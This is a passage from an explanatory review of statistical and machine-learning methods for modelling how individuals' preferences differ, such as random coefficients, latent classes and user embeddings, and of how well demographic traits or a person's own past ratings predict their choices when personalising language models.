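Younger respondents had an expected weight of 2.0, so a younger person with the same answers would keep an estimate of 2.0. Age therefore still changes the estimate by 0.96 after four answers, but by only 0.24 after 64. In the kidney survey, 16 of the 28 questions compared a younger patient with an older one, so with the same spread of remainders, k could be at most 0.5, even for someone who answered every question.

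The formula is only approximate when there are very few answers. If someone chose the younger patient all four times, the estimate from those answers alone would be infinite. The full random-coefficients model avoids this by multiplying the chance of the answers by the bell curve directly, as in the drinking example.

### The Moral Machine

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied random coefficients to a moral question. Its data came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. By October 2017 the site had collected more than 30 million answers from over 3 million people. A typical session has 13 dilemmas, with characters such as a doctor, a child or an elderly man.

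The researchers described each outcome with 18 features, such as how many of the people spared were young or were crossing on a red light. Each respondent had a weight for every feature, drawn from a normal distribution for their group. The model also estimated how the weights varied together. For example, if people who put a high weight on saving infants usually did the same for pregnant women, a respondent's answers about infants helped predict their answers about pregnant women.

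To test the model, Kim and colleagues fitted it to eight answers from each person and predicted the other five. They used samples of 4 to 128 people and compared the model with three simpler ones. Two of these used the same weights for everybody, one with weights for individual characters and the other with weights for the 18 features. The third gave each person separate weights but no common distribution. The full model's accuracy kept rising as the sample grew, but the third model's did not improve because it estimated each person's weights from that person's answers alone.

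The third comparison is a fairly weak test, since eight answers cannot determine 18 separate weights. The test also treated each random sample of the site's users as a single group, so it shows that using strangers' answers helps, but not that people in one country or culture share a norm. Kim and colleagues had each visitor's approximate location, so they could have let the expected weights differ by country.

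In response-time data from 1,727 Americans, people took longer over dilemmas where the model's predicted chance of their swerving was near 50 percent. This suggests that the estimated weights captured something about how hard the choices were.

### Latent classes

A latent-class model replaces the bell curve with a small number of groups, called classes. Everyone in a class has the same weights, but we don't know in advance who belongs to which class. Suppose 80 percent of respondents belong to a class with a weight of 2 on light drinking, and the other 20 percent to a class with no weight on drinking. We can infer a respondent's class from their answers to the four questions about drinking.

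| Times the respondent chose the heavy drinker | Chance of being in the class that cares about drinking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 41% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 1% |

This calculation requires the classes' sizes and weights, but to estimate those we would need to know who is in each class. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm gets around the problem by alternating between the two:

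1. Guess the size and weights of each class.
2. For each person, multiply the size of each class by the chance that a member would give that person's answers. Divide by the total over all classes to get the person's chance of belonging to each.
3. Refit each class's weights to everybody's answers, counting each person in proportion to their chance of belonging. Set the class's size to the average of those chances.
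4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

A respondent who chose the heavy drinker twice would count as 0.41 of a person in one class and 0.59 in the other. Each round improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm may stop at a solution that isn't the best, so researchers run it from several starting points.

The model can use traits by letting the class sizes depend on them. If respondents over 60 were split evenly between the two classes, someone over 60 who chose the heavy drinker twice would have a 15 percent chance of caring about drinking, not 41 percent. As with shrinkage, the model starts with an estimate based on the person's traits and revises it using their answers.

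Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use the EM algorithm to train a separate version of a language model for each class. In one test, they simulated users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, based on opinion polls from those countries. The class models predicted choices better than a single pooled model for Britain and Pakistan, but worse for Indonesia and Mexico. Weighted by the number of users from each country, accuracy was 74.2 percent with classes and 73.9 percent without. This small advantage may be overstated, because they scored each country with whichever class model performed best for it on the test data.

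Classes are easy to describe to a hospital committee or a development team, and they can represent groups with opposing preferences. But they leave out differences within each class, and Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably vary continuously.

### User embeddings

With a user embedding, each person can be a mixture of several types. The model learns K shared components, each a list of numbers, and K personal weights for each user. The user's embedding is the weighted sum of the components:

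e_i = a_i1v₁ + a_i2v₂ + … + a_iKv_K

Here v₁ to v_K are the components and a_i1 to a_iK are user i's personal weights. This is the low-rank table from the last section with a row for each person instead of each trait. If a reward model has 4,096 attributes, separate weights for 1,500 people would need over 6 million numbers. Ten components would need 40,960 numbers, plus 15,000 for the personal weights.

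*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) gives these numbers a geometric meaning. A neural network places each response at a point in space, and each user has an ideal point there. The closer a response is to that point, the more the user should like it. The components are typical ideal points, called prototypes. A user's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes, using the user's personal weights, which are positive and add up to 1. Suppose one prototype is a summary length of 100 words and the other is 300. A user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal length of 150 words, and should prefer a summary of 120 words to one of 200. No user in this model could have an ideal length of 50 words, because a weighted average cannot fall outside the range of the prototypes.

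If utility is minus the squared distance from the ideal point a, the difference between responses A and B is

U_A − U_B = |x_B|² − |x_A|² + 2a·(x_A − x_B)

where x_A and x_B are the responses' positions. The term |a|², which depends only on the user, has cancelled out, just as the effect of a trait alone did. What remains is a part common to everybody and an interaction between the user and the responses.

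During training, PAL calculates each user's ideal point, compares that point's distances from the two responses, and adjusts the network, prototypes and personal weights to assign a higher probability to the user's actual choice. For a new user, it keeps the network and prototypes fixed and fits only the K personal weights to that user's answers.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, feed the embedding directly into a chatbot. They place it before the prompt like ten extra words, though its numbers need not match any real words. They train the chatbot and the embeddings together with a version of direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model to favour the responses people chose, without fitting a separate reward model. Part of the training uses each user's own embedding, and the rest uses the same data with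 a generic embedding. The generic embedding captures what users have in common, and the chatbot uses it for new users.

This design can also use traits, because the chatbot receives a written description of the user alongside the embedding. It can rely on the description for a new user and learn the rest from their choices. Unlike the random-coefficients model, it does not explicitly calculate how much weight to give a few answers. Kirk and colleagues later tested this architecture with real people and found that personal embeddings gave only marginal gains over training on everyone's pooled preferences.

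To check what the embeddings had learned, Li, Zhou and colleagues simulated ten users who judged summaries only by length. Seven always chose the longer summary and three the shorter one. After training, the chatbot gave those three users empty summaries, although it had seen none in training. The researchers count this as a success, because someone who always prefers the shorter text should like an empty one best. But real people who like short summaries still want some content. The result also shows how far an embedding can extrapolate from a narrow set of choices.

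### When hidden types can be recovered

These methods usually produce classes or embeddings even when the data don't contain enough information to determine them. Shirali and colleagues proved that single anonymous choices between two options cannot, in general, reveal even average utility. Chidambaram and colleagues give a simple example for hidden types. If half the population has weights β and the other half has the opposite weights, −β, every comparison splits 50 to 50, just as it would if everyone chose at random.

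Linking answers to people helps, but the number of answers needed from each person grows with the number of types. Two answers per person cannot distinguish the earlier populations split 70 to 30 and 50 to 50, but a third answer to the same question can, because 27.3 percent of people in the first population would choose A three times, compared with 30.4 percent in the second. In general, identifying K types from repetitions of one question takes 2K − 1 answers per person, so five types would take nine. Varied questions can reveal more than repetitions, because the same weights have to account for a type's answers to every question.

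Choices among three options can identify types even if each person answers only once. Suppose half the population likes long responses and the other half likes short ones, and each person assigns utilities of −2, 0 and 2 to their worst, middle and best lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who like long responses | 2% | 12% | 87% |
| People who like short responses | 87% | 12% | 2% |
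| Both groups together | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| People who choose at random | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The mixed population would split evenly between any two of these lengths, but offering all three shows that few people want the middle one. Someone who picks the long response has compared it with both others, so that one choice provides some of the information that linked answers would. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a theorem by Fox and others (2012) that such choices determine the whole distribution of weights. The theorem assumes unlimited data, utility that is a weighted sum of attributes, attributes that vary widely enough, and no relation between people's weights and the options they are shown.

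In practice the gain may be modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people of three personality types, two of which had exactly opposite preferences, and each person gave one answer. Using choices among three options raised accuracy for the two opposed types from 51.5 and 55.0 percent to 58.4 percent for both, but lowered it slightly for the third type. Models trained on much more data, with the true types known, reached 76 and 77 percent for the opposed types.

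A class of people who seem to choose at random may have no preference or may waver between two. Saravanan and colleagues show that asking the same people again cannot distinguish indifference from wavering, but letting them decline to choose can. If 70 percent choose A when they have to pick, as many as 60 percent of the answers could come from people with no preference who pick at random. Separating lasting disagreement, wavering and indifference therefore requires a survey that both repeats questions and lets people abstain.

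### Anonymised data and examples in context

Some recent methods appear to avoid these limits. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) describes one that learns "preference directions" without knowing who gave which answer. It represents each option as a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected option's list from the chosen option's. It then uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most. A new user answers some questions, and the method gives more weight to the directions that predict those answers well.

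In simulated control tasks, this approach predicted new users' choices better than a pooled model. For a robot arm with four possible targets, its accuracy was 93.5 percent, compared with 54.7 percent for the pooled model. For a walking humanoid, the difference was much smaller, at 77.9 percent compared with 76.3 percent. Each simulated user cared about a single objective, which makes their preferences unusually simple.

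These results are consistent with the impossibility proofs. Reversing a person's choice changes the sign of the difference between the two options but not its contribution to the variation around zero. The anonymous answers can therefore affect the principal components only through the average difference, which does not show how people disagree. The components mainly describe how the options vary, and the information about a new user's preferences comes from that user's own answers.

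Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, also start from a new person's answers but do not refit any weights. They train a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on sets of answers from many people. The trained transformer then reads a few choices by someone new and predicts the next one. They argue that this is impossible to do correctly from binary choices alone, and that adding response times solves the problem.

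Their proof covers only a simplified transformer with one layer, which averages the person's answers and multiplies the result by a fixed table of numbers. For questions where the options differ by one unit of a single attribute, the average answer (counting +1 for the better option and −1 for the worse) is 0.46 for a person with a weight of 1, 0.76 for a weight of 2 and 0.96 for a weight of 4. A multiplier that gets the first person right would estimate the others at 1.65 and 2.09 instead of 2 and 4, but the log-odds of the same answers would recover all three weights. As Chidambaram and colleagues point out, ordinary logistic regression can recover the weights of many attributes if one person makes enough varied choices. So the failure comes from the simplified model rather than from binary choices, although response times may still reduce the number of answers needed.

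### How many classes or components

Adding classes almost always improves the fit to the training data, so researchers need another way to choose the number of classes. One option is to penalize complexity. Under the Bayesian information criterion, for example, the log-likelihood must rise by at least half the natural logarithm of the sample size for each added parameter. In the kidney survey, another class would add three weights and a class size. With 289 respondents, the log-likelihood would have to rise by 4 × ½ × ln 289 = 11.3. Using the 8,092 answers as the sample size instead would raise this threshold to 18.0. Because each respondent's answers are linked, the right sample size lies somewhere in between.

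A more direct check is to hold back some of each person's answers and see which number of classes predicts them best. The researcher should also leave some people out of the training data, use a few of their answers to place them in classes, and test the model on the rest. If accuracy rises on the training data but falls on held-back answers, the model is overfitting. Other warning signs are classes with only a handful of members, classes that change when the algorithm starts from a different guess, and extreme personal weights for people who gave few answers.

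In simulations by Chen and colleagues, extra prototypes caused overfitting and reduced accuracy when each user had given too few answers. With enough answers, accuracy was highest once the number of prototypes reached the true number of types. On real judgements of summaries, accuracy for known users was 59.3 percent with one prototype, 59.7 with five and 59.5 with ten. Chen and colleagues suggest that the annotators had too little room to disagree, because they followed a strict rubric and the project kept only those who agreed sufficiently with its researchers. When Chen and colleagues added artificial differences in colour preference to a dataset of images, PAL reached 95.2 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for a pooled model.

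Small tests can make the choice look clearer than it is. Li, Zhou and colleagues compared 10 and 100 components on PRISM, where a person typically contributes 19 comparisons. An AI judge preferred the personalised responses to those of an ordinary model 61.8 percent of the time with 10 components and 65.8 percent with 100, a difference of only three responses in 76 test cases. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) divided 21 annotators into two groups. The two group models predicted 53.2 and 52.7 percent of choices correctly, and a pooled model predicted 52.1 percent. They conclude that grouping helped, but all three models were close to chance, and they did not compare these groups with random ones.

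Even when the data support a particular number of classes, there may not be that many types of people. If people's weights follow a bell curve, a latent-class model will divide the curve into sections, and a larger survey will support more sections.

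## How well demographic traits predict preferences

Hidden classes and user embeddings both require answers from each person. A developer may know only a few traits of a new person, such as age, gender and country. These traits help only if people who share them also tend to share preferences. Most researchers who have tested this used ratings of texts, such as how offensive a comment is. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they held out different parts of their data for testing.

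### Known people and new people

The answers to the kidney survey form a table with a row for each of the 289 respondents and a column for each of the 28 questions. To test a model, a researcher hides some of the answers, fits the model to the rest and predicts the hidden ones. Hiding whole columns tests predictions about new questions for people whose other answers were used to fit the model, while hiding whole rows tests predictions for people with no answers in the fitting data.

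If the researcher hides columns, traits can seem to predict preferences when they only identify individuals. Suppose the survey includes only one 67-year-old retired nurse from Ohio, and she usually chooses the older patient. A flexible model can learn that 67-year-old retired nurses from Ohio prefer older patients. It will then predict her hidden answers well, but only because the description identifies her, as an arbitrary ID number would. If the researcher hides her whole row, the description helps only if her preferences resemble those of other older people, nurses or Ohioans.

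A combination of demographic traits is often enough to identify one person. Six age bands, two genders, five racial groups and five levels of education make 300 combinations, more than there were people in the kidney survey. Many respondents would have a combination that nobody else had.

When a person's row is hidden, the training data still contains other people's answers to every question. Only the person is new, so the test isolates how much the traits help. A developer who expects new people to ask new questions should hide rows and columns together.

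### Five rating tasks

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran both tests on the same data in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five public datasets in which people in the United States had rated the intimacy of tweets, the sentiment of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the safety of conversations with an AI. The combined data included 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts by 2,614 raters, and each rater's age, gender, race and education. The average number of ratings per person ranged from 41 for sentiment to about 350 for safety.

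The researchers trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict the rating that a particular person gave a text. One version received only the text. The others also received the rater's traits, their identification number, or both. The researchers trained each version 30 times from different random starting points to detect small differences between versions.

| Information added to the text | New texts, known raters | New raters |
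|---|---|---|
| Traits | Better than text alone | Almost no change |
| Identification number | Much better than text alone | Almost no change |
| Both | About the same as the number alone | Almost no change |

The identification numbers could not have helped with new raters, because the model had never seen those numbers in training. The traits made almost no difference, although they could have helped.

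To see why traits had helped with known raters, Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters who had a unique combination of traits with raters who had one of the most common combinations. Predictions improved most for raters with unique combinations and did not improve consistently for the others. The model had apparently used the traits to identify individual raters. If it had learned how women or older people tend to rate texts, its predictions should have improved for both groups.

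When given the raters' identification numbers, the model also came closer to the actual spread of ratings on texts that people disagreed about. The raters therefore differed in ways that the model could learn from their previous ratings, but not from these four traits.

Since these were ratings, traits could also have helped by predicting how strictly someone rated, which would not help in the kidney survey. However, the study covered only one country and used a fairly small language model. A supplementary test with another small model, Mistral 7B, gave similar results.

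### Studies in which traits helped

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, had reached a more favourable conclusion. They predicted how offensive individual raters would find online comments, on a scale from 0 to 4. The raters had answered a short survey about what they did online, whether they had seen or received toxic comments, and whether they thought such comments were a problem.

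| Information given to the model | Average error in the predicted rating |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.88 |
| Text and identification number | 0.92 |
| Text and demographic traits | 0.79 |
| Text and survey answers | 0.79 |
| Text, traits and survey answers | 0.69 |

This test held out comments but not raters, so the model was tested on people whose other ratings it had seen in training. Fewer than 9 percent of the combinations of traits and survey answers belonged to more than one rater, so the fullest descriptions nearly always identified a single person. Identification numbers nevertheless made the predictions slightly worse. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that their language model made poor use of arbitrary numbers. Their comparison with another system tested on the same data, jury learning, supports this, because jury learning's error fell from 0.81 with traits alone to 0.61 when identification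 numbers were added.

A model whose only information about each rater was race, use of social media and opinion on whether toxic comments are a problem also had an error of 0.79. This result is harder to dismiss because an average of 31 raters shared each combination of answers, so most combinations could not have identified an individual rater. Some information about a rater therefore probably carries over to other people, although one of the three questions asked for an opinion close to the one the model was predicting. The size of the benefit is uncertain. A model given the text and the rater's gender had an error of 1.0, and even a useless trait should not make predictions that much worse than text alone, so the results may vary a good deal between training runs.

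Zhang and Çöltekin also argue that combinations of traits contribute substantially. Their best model for hate speech had an F1 score of 0.725, while a model that saw only the text scored 0.415. But the text-only model learned to predict the majority's verdict and the other learned individual ratings, so access to traits was not the only difference between them. The gap also depended heavily on the language model that processed the comments. BERT scored 0.708 with traits and 0.698 without, and RoBERTa scored 0.710 and 0.702. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. For toxic comments, traits raised the score by about 0.03 with either BERT or RoBERTa.

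The hate-speech and toxicity tests also held out texts. Judging by the reported counts, all but one of the 2,263 raters in the hate-speech test also appeared in the training data. About a third of the raters in the toxicity test were new, but the F1 scores combine them with the known raters. The results therefore do not show whether traits helped predict the ratings of new raters.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used random groups as a control in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. They used 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people from the same collection of toxic comments. Their network had a separate output layer for each rater, and they added a layer shared by everyone in a group, such as an age band. They then reassigned the raters to groups at random and trained the network again. The network did not predict ratings significantly better with real groups than with random groups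 or no groups. For women, for example, the F1 score was 62.3 with real groups, 62.4 with random groups and 62.2 with no groups.

Zhang and Çöltekin object that about 20 ratings per person are too few to train a separate layer for each rater. This is a reasonable criticism of the network, but a shared layer should help most when there is little data about each person. The study also tested only one trait at a time, and only on people who had already given ratings, so it mainly shows that a single trait adds little to a person's own ratings.

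### Prompting with a profile

Developers can also describe a person to a language model and ask how that person would answer, without training it on anyone's ratings. The model then can't use the description to identify an individual and recall their ratings, unless those ratings were in its earlier training data. In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tried this with 17 models and seven datasets, using prompts that described a person's gender, race, age, education and politics.

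On the two datasets that included the raters' real profiles, adding the profile improved the accuracy of two large models by 1 to 4 percentage points. InstructGPT rose from 43 to 44 percent on toxicity and from 34 to 37 percent on sentiment. OPT-IML rose from 42 to 45 percent on toxicity and from 28 to 32 percent on sentiment.

These gains are small, and they may not come from the profiles' content. A longer prompt that asks the model to imagine a person might help even if it describes the wrong person, so a fair control would pair each rater with someone else's profile. Beck and colleagues also found that profiles changed a model's predictions much more than they improved them, and in an extreme case more than 80 percent of one model's predictions changed. No text's predicted label changed in every model, and the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

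These models are several generations old, and current ones may be much better at predicting how opinions vary between groups. But if two people with the same profile disagree, any model given only the profile still has to make the same prediction for both.

### Why group differences say little about individuals

Two groups can differ in their average preferences even if membership says little about any one person. Suppose half of a population is older and half is younger, and their average weights on a patient's youth are 0.2 standard deviations apart. If the variance within each group is 1, each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average, and the groups account for this share of the total variance:

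0.1² / (1 + 0.1²) = 0.0099

Age group would account for about 1 percent of the variance in the weight people put on youth. A randomly chosen younger person would put more weight on youth than a randomly chosen older person 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if age made no difference. Knowing someone's age group would reduce the typical error in predicting that weight by about half a percent. Even five unrelated traits of this strength would together account for only about 5 percent of the variance.

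A survey could still detect the difference easily. With 500 people in each group, the difference would be 3.2 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce one that large in only about 1 in 600 surveys. The groups also help predict totals. Individual differences mostly cancel out in a large sample, so the average weight of 1,000 randomly chosen older people would vary by only about 0.03 standard deviations from sample to sample, much less than the gap of 0.2 between the groups. A hospital could therefore use respondents' ages to correct an unrepresentative survey, even though it could learn little about any one respondent from their age.

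Real group differences can be somewhat larger than in this example. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed the instructions that PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote for an ideal AI model. They recorded which values each person mentioned and estimated how these varied with age, gender, education, region and other traits. Overall, 49 percent asked for truthfulness and 23 percent asked for friendliness or support.

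| Group | Value requested | Difference from comparable people |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Friendliness or support | 12.5 points less often |
| People with a graduate or professional degree | Truthfulness | 10.7 points more often |
| Latin Americans | Truthfulness | 13.3 points less often |
| People in Nordic countries | Customisation | 19.2 points more often |
| People in Germanic Europe | Prudence, such as admitting uncertainty | 21.4 points more often |

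The regional differences are the largest, but also among the least certain. For Germanic Europe, the 95 percent confidence interval in the full results runs from 13 to 35 points. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined 13 values without predicting which groups would differ, and used the same data to decide which groups to merge. They call the analysis exploratory, and some of the differences may be due to chance. People also wrote down whatever came to mind, so someone who left out truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

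The gender difference shows why a real effect may not improve predictions. If half the participants were men, about 30 percent of women and 17 percent of men would have asked for friendliness or support, and gender would account for about 2 percent of the variation in who asked. Because most women and most men did not ask, the best guess for everyone is that they didn't, which is right 77 percent of the time whether or not we know the person's gender. Orlikowski and colleagues scored their models' best guesses in the 2025 study, so they could have missed small changes in probability. But such changes are probably of little use for predicting individual preferences. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that personal information improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points when predicting which responses PRISM participants would rate higher.

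### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for groups. Orlikowski and colleagues trace the idea to a 1950 paper by Robinson and give an example from research on toxic language. White raters are on average more likely to label African American English as toxic, but that doesn't mean every white rater is.

Group figures can even point in the wrong direction. Suppose two regions answer a question about a younger and an older patient.

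| | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents who are older | 20% | 60% |
| Younger respondents who choose the younger patient | 60% | 80% |
| Older respondents who choose the younger patient | 50% | 70% |
| All respondents who choose the younger patient | 58% | 74% |

In both regions, older respondents are 10 points less likely than younger ones to choose the younger patient. But the region with more older respondents favours that patient more strongly, so someone who saw only the first and last rows might wrongly conclude that older people prefer younger patients. Something about Region 2 other than the age of its respondents, such as its religion or its health service, must explain the difference between the regions.

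The same problem can arise when researchers compare countries. People in richer countries may ask for more customisation even if richer people within each country don't. A model fitted to individual answers avoids this mistake if it includes both the country and the person's own income. But a developer can still misread such a model by treating a country's average as the preference of everyone who lives there.

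### Which traits predict better

Attitudes related to the question tend to predict preferences better than demographic traits do. When Fleisig and colleagues gave their model one fact about each rater, its error was lowest, at 0.87, when that fact was whether the rater thought toxic comments were a problem. Race came next, at 0.88, while gender, education and political leaning each gave an error of about 1.0. Orlikowski and colleagues mention a study of sexism that also found task-related attitudes more important than demographic traits.

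An attitude such as blaming heavy drinkers for their illness may be little more than another measure of the preference, but it can still be useful for prediction. Asking about attitudes may also be less intrusive. Fleisig and colleagues point out that a few questions about attitudes could replace some of the demographic ones, especially on sensitive subjects such as sexual orientation.

Relevant experience may matter too. Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, asked 57 people to judge responses that an AI system had rewritten to make them less harmful. Ratings varied with participants' native language, experience of working with AI and familiarity with annotation. But only six participants had annotated data before, so the finding about annotation is tentative.

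Zhang and Çöltekin ranked traits another way, by checking whether raters whom their learned representation placed close together had traits in common. In the hate-speech data, 63 percent of a rater's 50 nearest neighbours shared the rater's level of education, compared with 24 percent expected by chance. They conclude that education is strongly associated with people's judgements. But the network calculated the positions from traits that included education, so people with the same education would tend to be close together even if education had nothing to do with their ratings. A comparison with an untrained network would show how much of the clustering came from the ratings.

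Demographic traits should matter more when the content concerns the group itself. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) cite evidence that raters from some groups, such as LGBTQ people, find content attacking their own group more toxic than other raters do. Their test covered toxic comments of all kinds, and they suggest this is one reason it found no benefit from using demographic traits.

A broad sample of comments can easily hide such an effect. Suppose members of a group rate comments about their group 1 point higher than other people do, but rate everything else the same way. If 5 percent of the comments are about the group, members' average rating across all comments will be only 0.05 points higher. A model should therefore include an interaction between belonging to the group and a comment being about that group, and the survey has to show members enough of these comments to estimate it.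 Similarly, in the kidney survey, respondents' age seems more likely to affect the weight they give to a patient's age than the weight they give to a patient's drinking.

Fleisig and colleagues tested their model on people who belonged to the group that a comment targeted. Traits and survey answers together reduced the error in these people's predicted ratings from 0.89 to 0.73, or 18 percent. That is slightly less than the 22 percent improvement for raters in general, so the result does not show that traits matter more in these cases. However, mistakes in identifying the targeted groups may have hidden a larger effect, because the system that predicted those groups got the full list right for only 58 percent of the comments the researchers checked.

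### Checking whether traits help

A researcher can check whether traits are worth using before relying on them:

1. Divide the respondents into five groups. Set each group aside in turn, with all its answers, and fit the models to the other four.
2. Fit a pooled model and a model with traits to the same individual answers. The two models should otherwise be as similar as possible.
3. Compare the chances that the models gave to the answers of the people set aside, as well as how often their best guesses were right.
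4. Shuffle the profiles randomly among respondents, keeping each profile intact, and repeat the test. Any improvement that remains does not come from the traits.
5. Repeat the comparison for questions that concern a particular group, if the survey has enough of them.
6. Calculate the improvement for each person, and use the variation between people to judge whether the average improvement could be due to chance.

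The number of people usually limits this test more than the number of answers. Suppose traits improve accuracy by 1 percentage point on average in the kidney survey, but the improvement varies between people with a standard deviation of 8 points. Testing on one held-out group of 58 people gives a standard error of 8/√58, or about 1.05 points, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. Testing on each of the five groups in turn covers all 289 respondents and reduces the standard error to about 0.47 points. The improvement is then about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence that traits help.

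## How much a person's own answers add

Developers often have a record of what a person liked before, which is more useful than the person's age or country. A model that uses this record should beat a pooled model if people differ enough and the record is long enough. Chen and colleagues checked both conditions in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using 29,347 responses that 1,396 PRISM participants rated at the start of about six conversations each.

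### Stable differences and small gains

Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of every response, such as its length, its use of lists and whether it refused the request. They estimated how much each feature raised or lowered a response's rating relative to the other answers to the same message, which removes differences in how strictly people rate. Length had the largest effect. With the other features held equal, a response one standard deviation longer than average for its conversation scored 5.6 points higher out of 100.

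To see whether people differed, the researchers split each weight into a part that stays with the person and a part that changes between conversations. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, and the lasting part had a standard deviation of 0.17. If these weights follow a bell curve, one person in six has a weight above 0.40, and about one in eleven prefers shorter responses. Five of the twelve features showed lasting differences after a correction for multiple tests. But this evidence depends on the model's assumptions, and a cruder method that assumes less gave an interval for length that included zero.

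Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of that person's conversations. The two sets of estimates hardly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.02 across the features. The researchers also used a pooled model to predict which of two responses a participant would rate higher in a conversation they had held back, and it was right for 65.8 percent of pairs.

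| Change to the pooled model | Effect on accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add the person's comments on other conversations, such as requests for shorter answers | +0.13 |
| Add the person's taste for particular AI models | +0.13 |
| Add what the person wrote about an ideal AI | +0.06 |
| Add the person's own weights on the features | −0.02 |
| Add the person's reasons for earlier choices | −0.17 |
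| Add the importance the person gave to seven qualities, as changes to the feature weights | −0.23 |
| Add demographic traits and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points is one more correct prediction in about 770. Comments were the only personal information for which the gain's 95 percent interval lay above zero (0.02 to 0.24), and with twelve comparisons even that gain could be due to chance. Demographic traits probably made predictions worse because they gave the model more chance patterns to fit. The better pooled model learned directly from pairs of responses and let features combine in more complicated ways. Its gain was more than eight times the largest gain from personal information.

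Personal weights were not completely useless. They slightly improved predictions of the ratings themselves, though not of which response would come out ahead.

### Why a real difference may not change a prediction

As with the gender difference in requests for friendliness, a personal weight improves accuracy only if it changes the model's best guess. Suppose two responses are identical except that one is two standard deviations longer, and everything the model leaves out adds variation with a standard deviation of 1.4 to the difference between their ratings. A person with the average weight on length, 0.23, will rate the longer response higher 63 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a person with a weight of 0.40 and 53 percent for a person with a weight of 0.06. The best guess for all three is the longer response, even though they care about length to very different degrees.

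The guess should change only for the 9 percent or so who prefer shorter responses, and most of them prefer shorter ones only slightly. In this example, a model with each person's exact weight would be right 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for a pooled model. The gain would be larger for pairs in which the shorter response was better in other ways, because a modest difference in weight could then change which response a person preferred.

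A person's average weight is also an imperfect guide to any one conversation. For most features, weights varied at least as much across one person's conversations as between people. For example, someone may want a full explanation of a visa rule but only two lines about a film.

### How many conversations a personal weight needs

No developer has anyone's exact weight. The fraction k in the shrinkage formula, also known as reliability, shows how far to trust an estimate. If s² is again the variance between people and e² is now the error variance for a single conversation, the reliability after n conversations is

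reliability = s² / (s² + e²/n)

This is also the correlation we should expect between two independent estimates for the same people, each from n conversations. If r is the reliability for some number of conversations, the reliability for m times as many is

R = mr / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Psychologists call this the Spearman-Brown formula and use it to decide how long a test should be. Chen and colleagues simulated participants whose weights on length varied as much as the fitted model implied. The correlation between halves, each with about three conversations, was 0.044. For a reliability of 0.5 we need

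m = 0.5 × (1 − 0.044) / (0.044 × 0.5) = 21.7

which is about 65 conversations.

| Conversations per person | Reliability of the weight on length | Correlation between estimated and true weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 65 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 260 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

With six conversations, a person's weight after shrinkage lies only about 8 percent of the way from the average to the value their own ratings suggest. These estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.05 around 0.23, so practically none fall below zero. In the example above, the personal model would put the longer response first for almost everyone, as the pooled model does.

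The rows beyond six conversations are extrapolated on the assumption that people's weights stay the same and that the sixtieth conversation is as informative as the first. They also depend heavily on the starting correlation. When Chen and colleagues doubled the spread of the lasting differences, the simulated correlations rose to at most 0.133, which would reduce the requirement to about 20 conversations. The average correlation in the real data, 0.021, would raise it to about 140. Since PRISM participants rated nearly four responses to each opening message, 65 conversations would mean about 240 ratings.

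A survey designed for the purpose can be more efficient. The kidney patients differed only in three attributes that the researchers chose to vary, while chatbot responses differ in dozens of ways at once. But the gain can still be small. Even with at least 300 answers per person, Sheraz and colleagues' separate kidney models gained at most 1.8 percentage points.

### A blind test two years later

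Predicting ratings of old responses tests personalisation only indirectly. A more direct test is to ask people whether they like new responses that a personalised chatbot writes for them. Kirk and colleagues did this in *PRISM-X* with the 530 returning participants, who came from 52 countries.

Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which. The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had already trained on general feedback. Kirk and colleagues trained a pooled version on everybody's PRISM preferences, and a personalised version on the same data with a user embedding for each participant. The fourth model received a written description of the participant in its prompt. Participants wrote an opening message, picked the best of the four responses, talked to all four models and then rated each from 0 to 100. They did this four times, including once about their emotional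 wellbeing, a subject the original study had not set.

| Model | Chosen first | Rating compared with the base model | Weekly price people would pay compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
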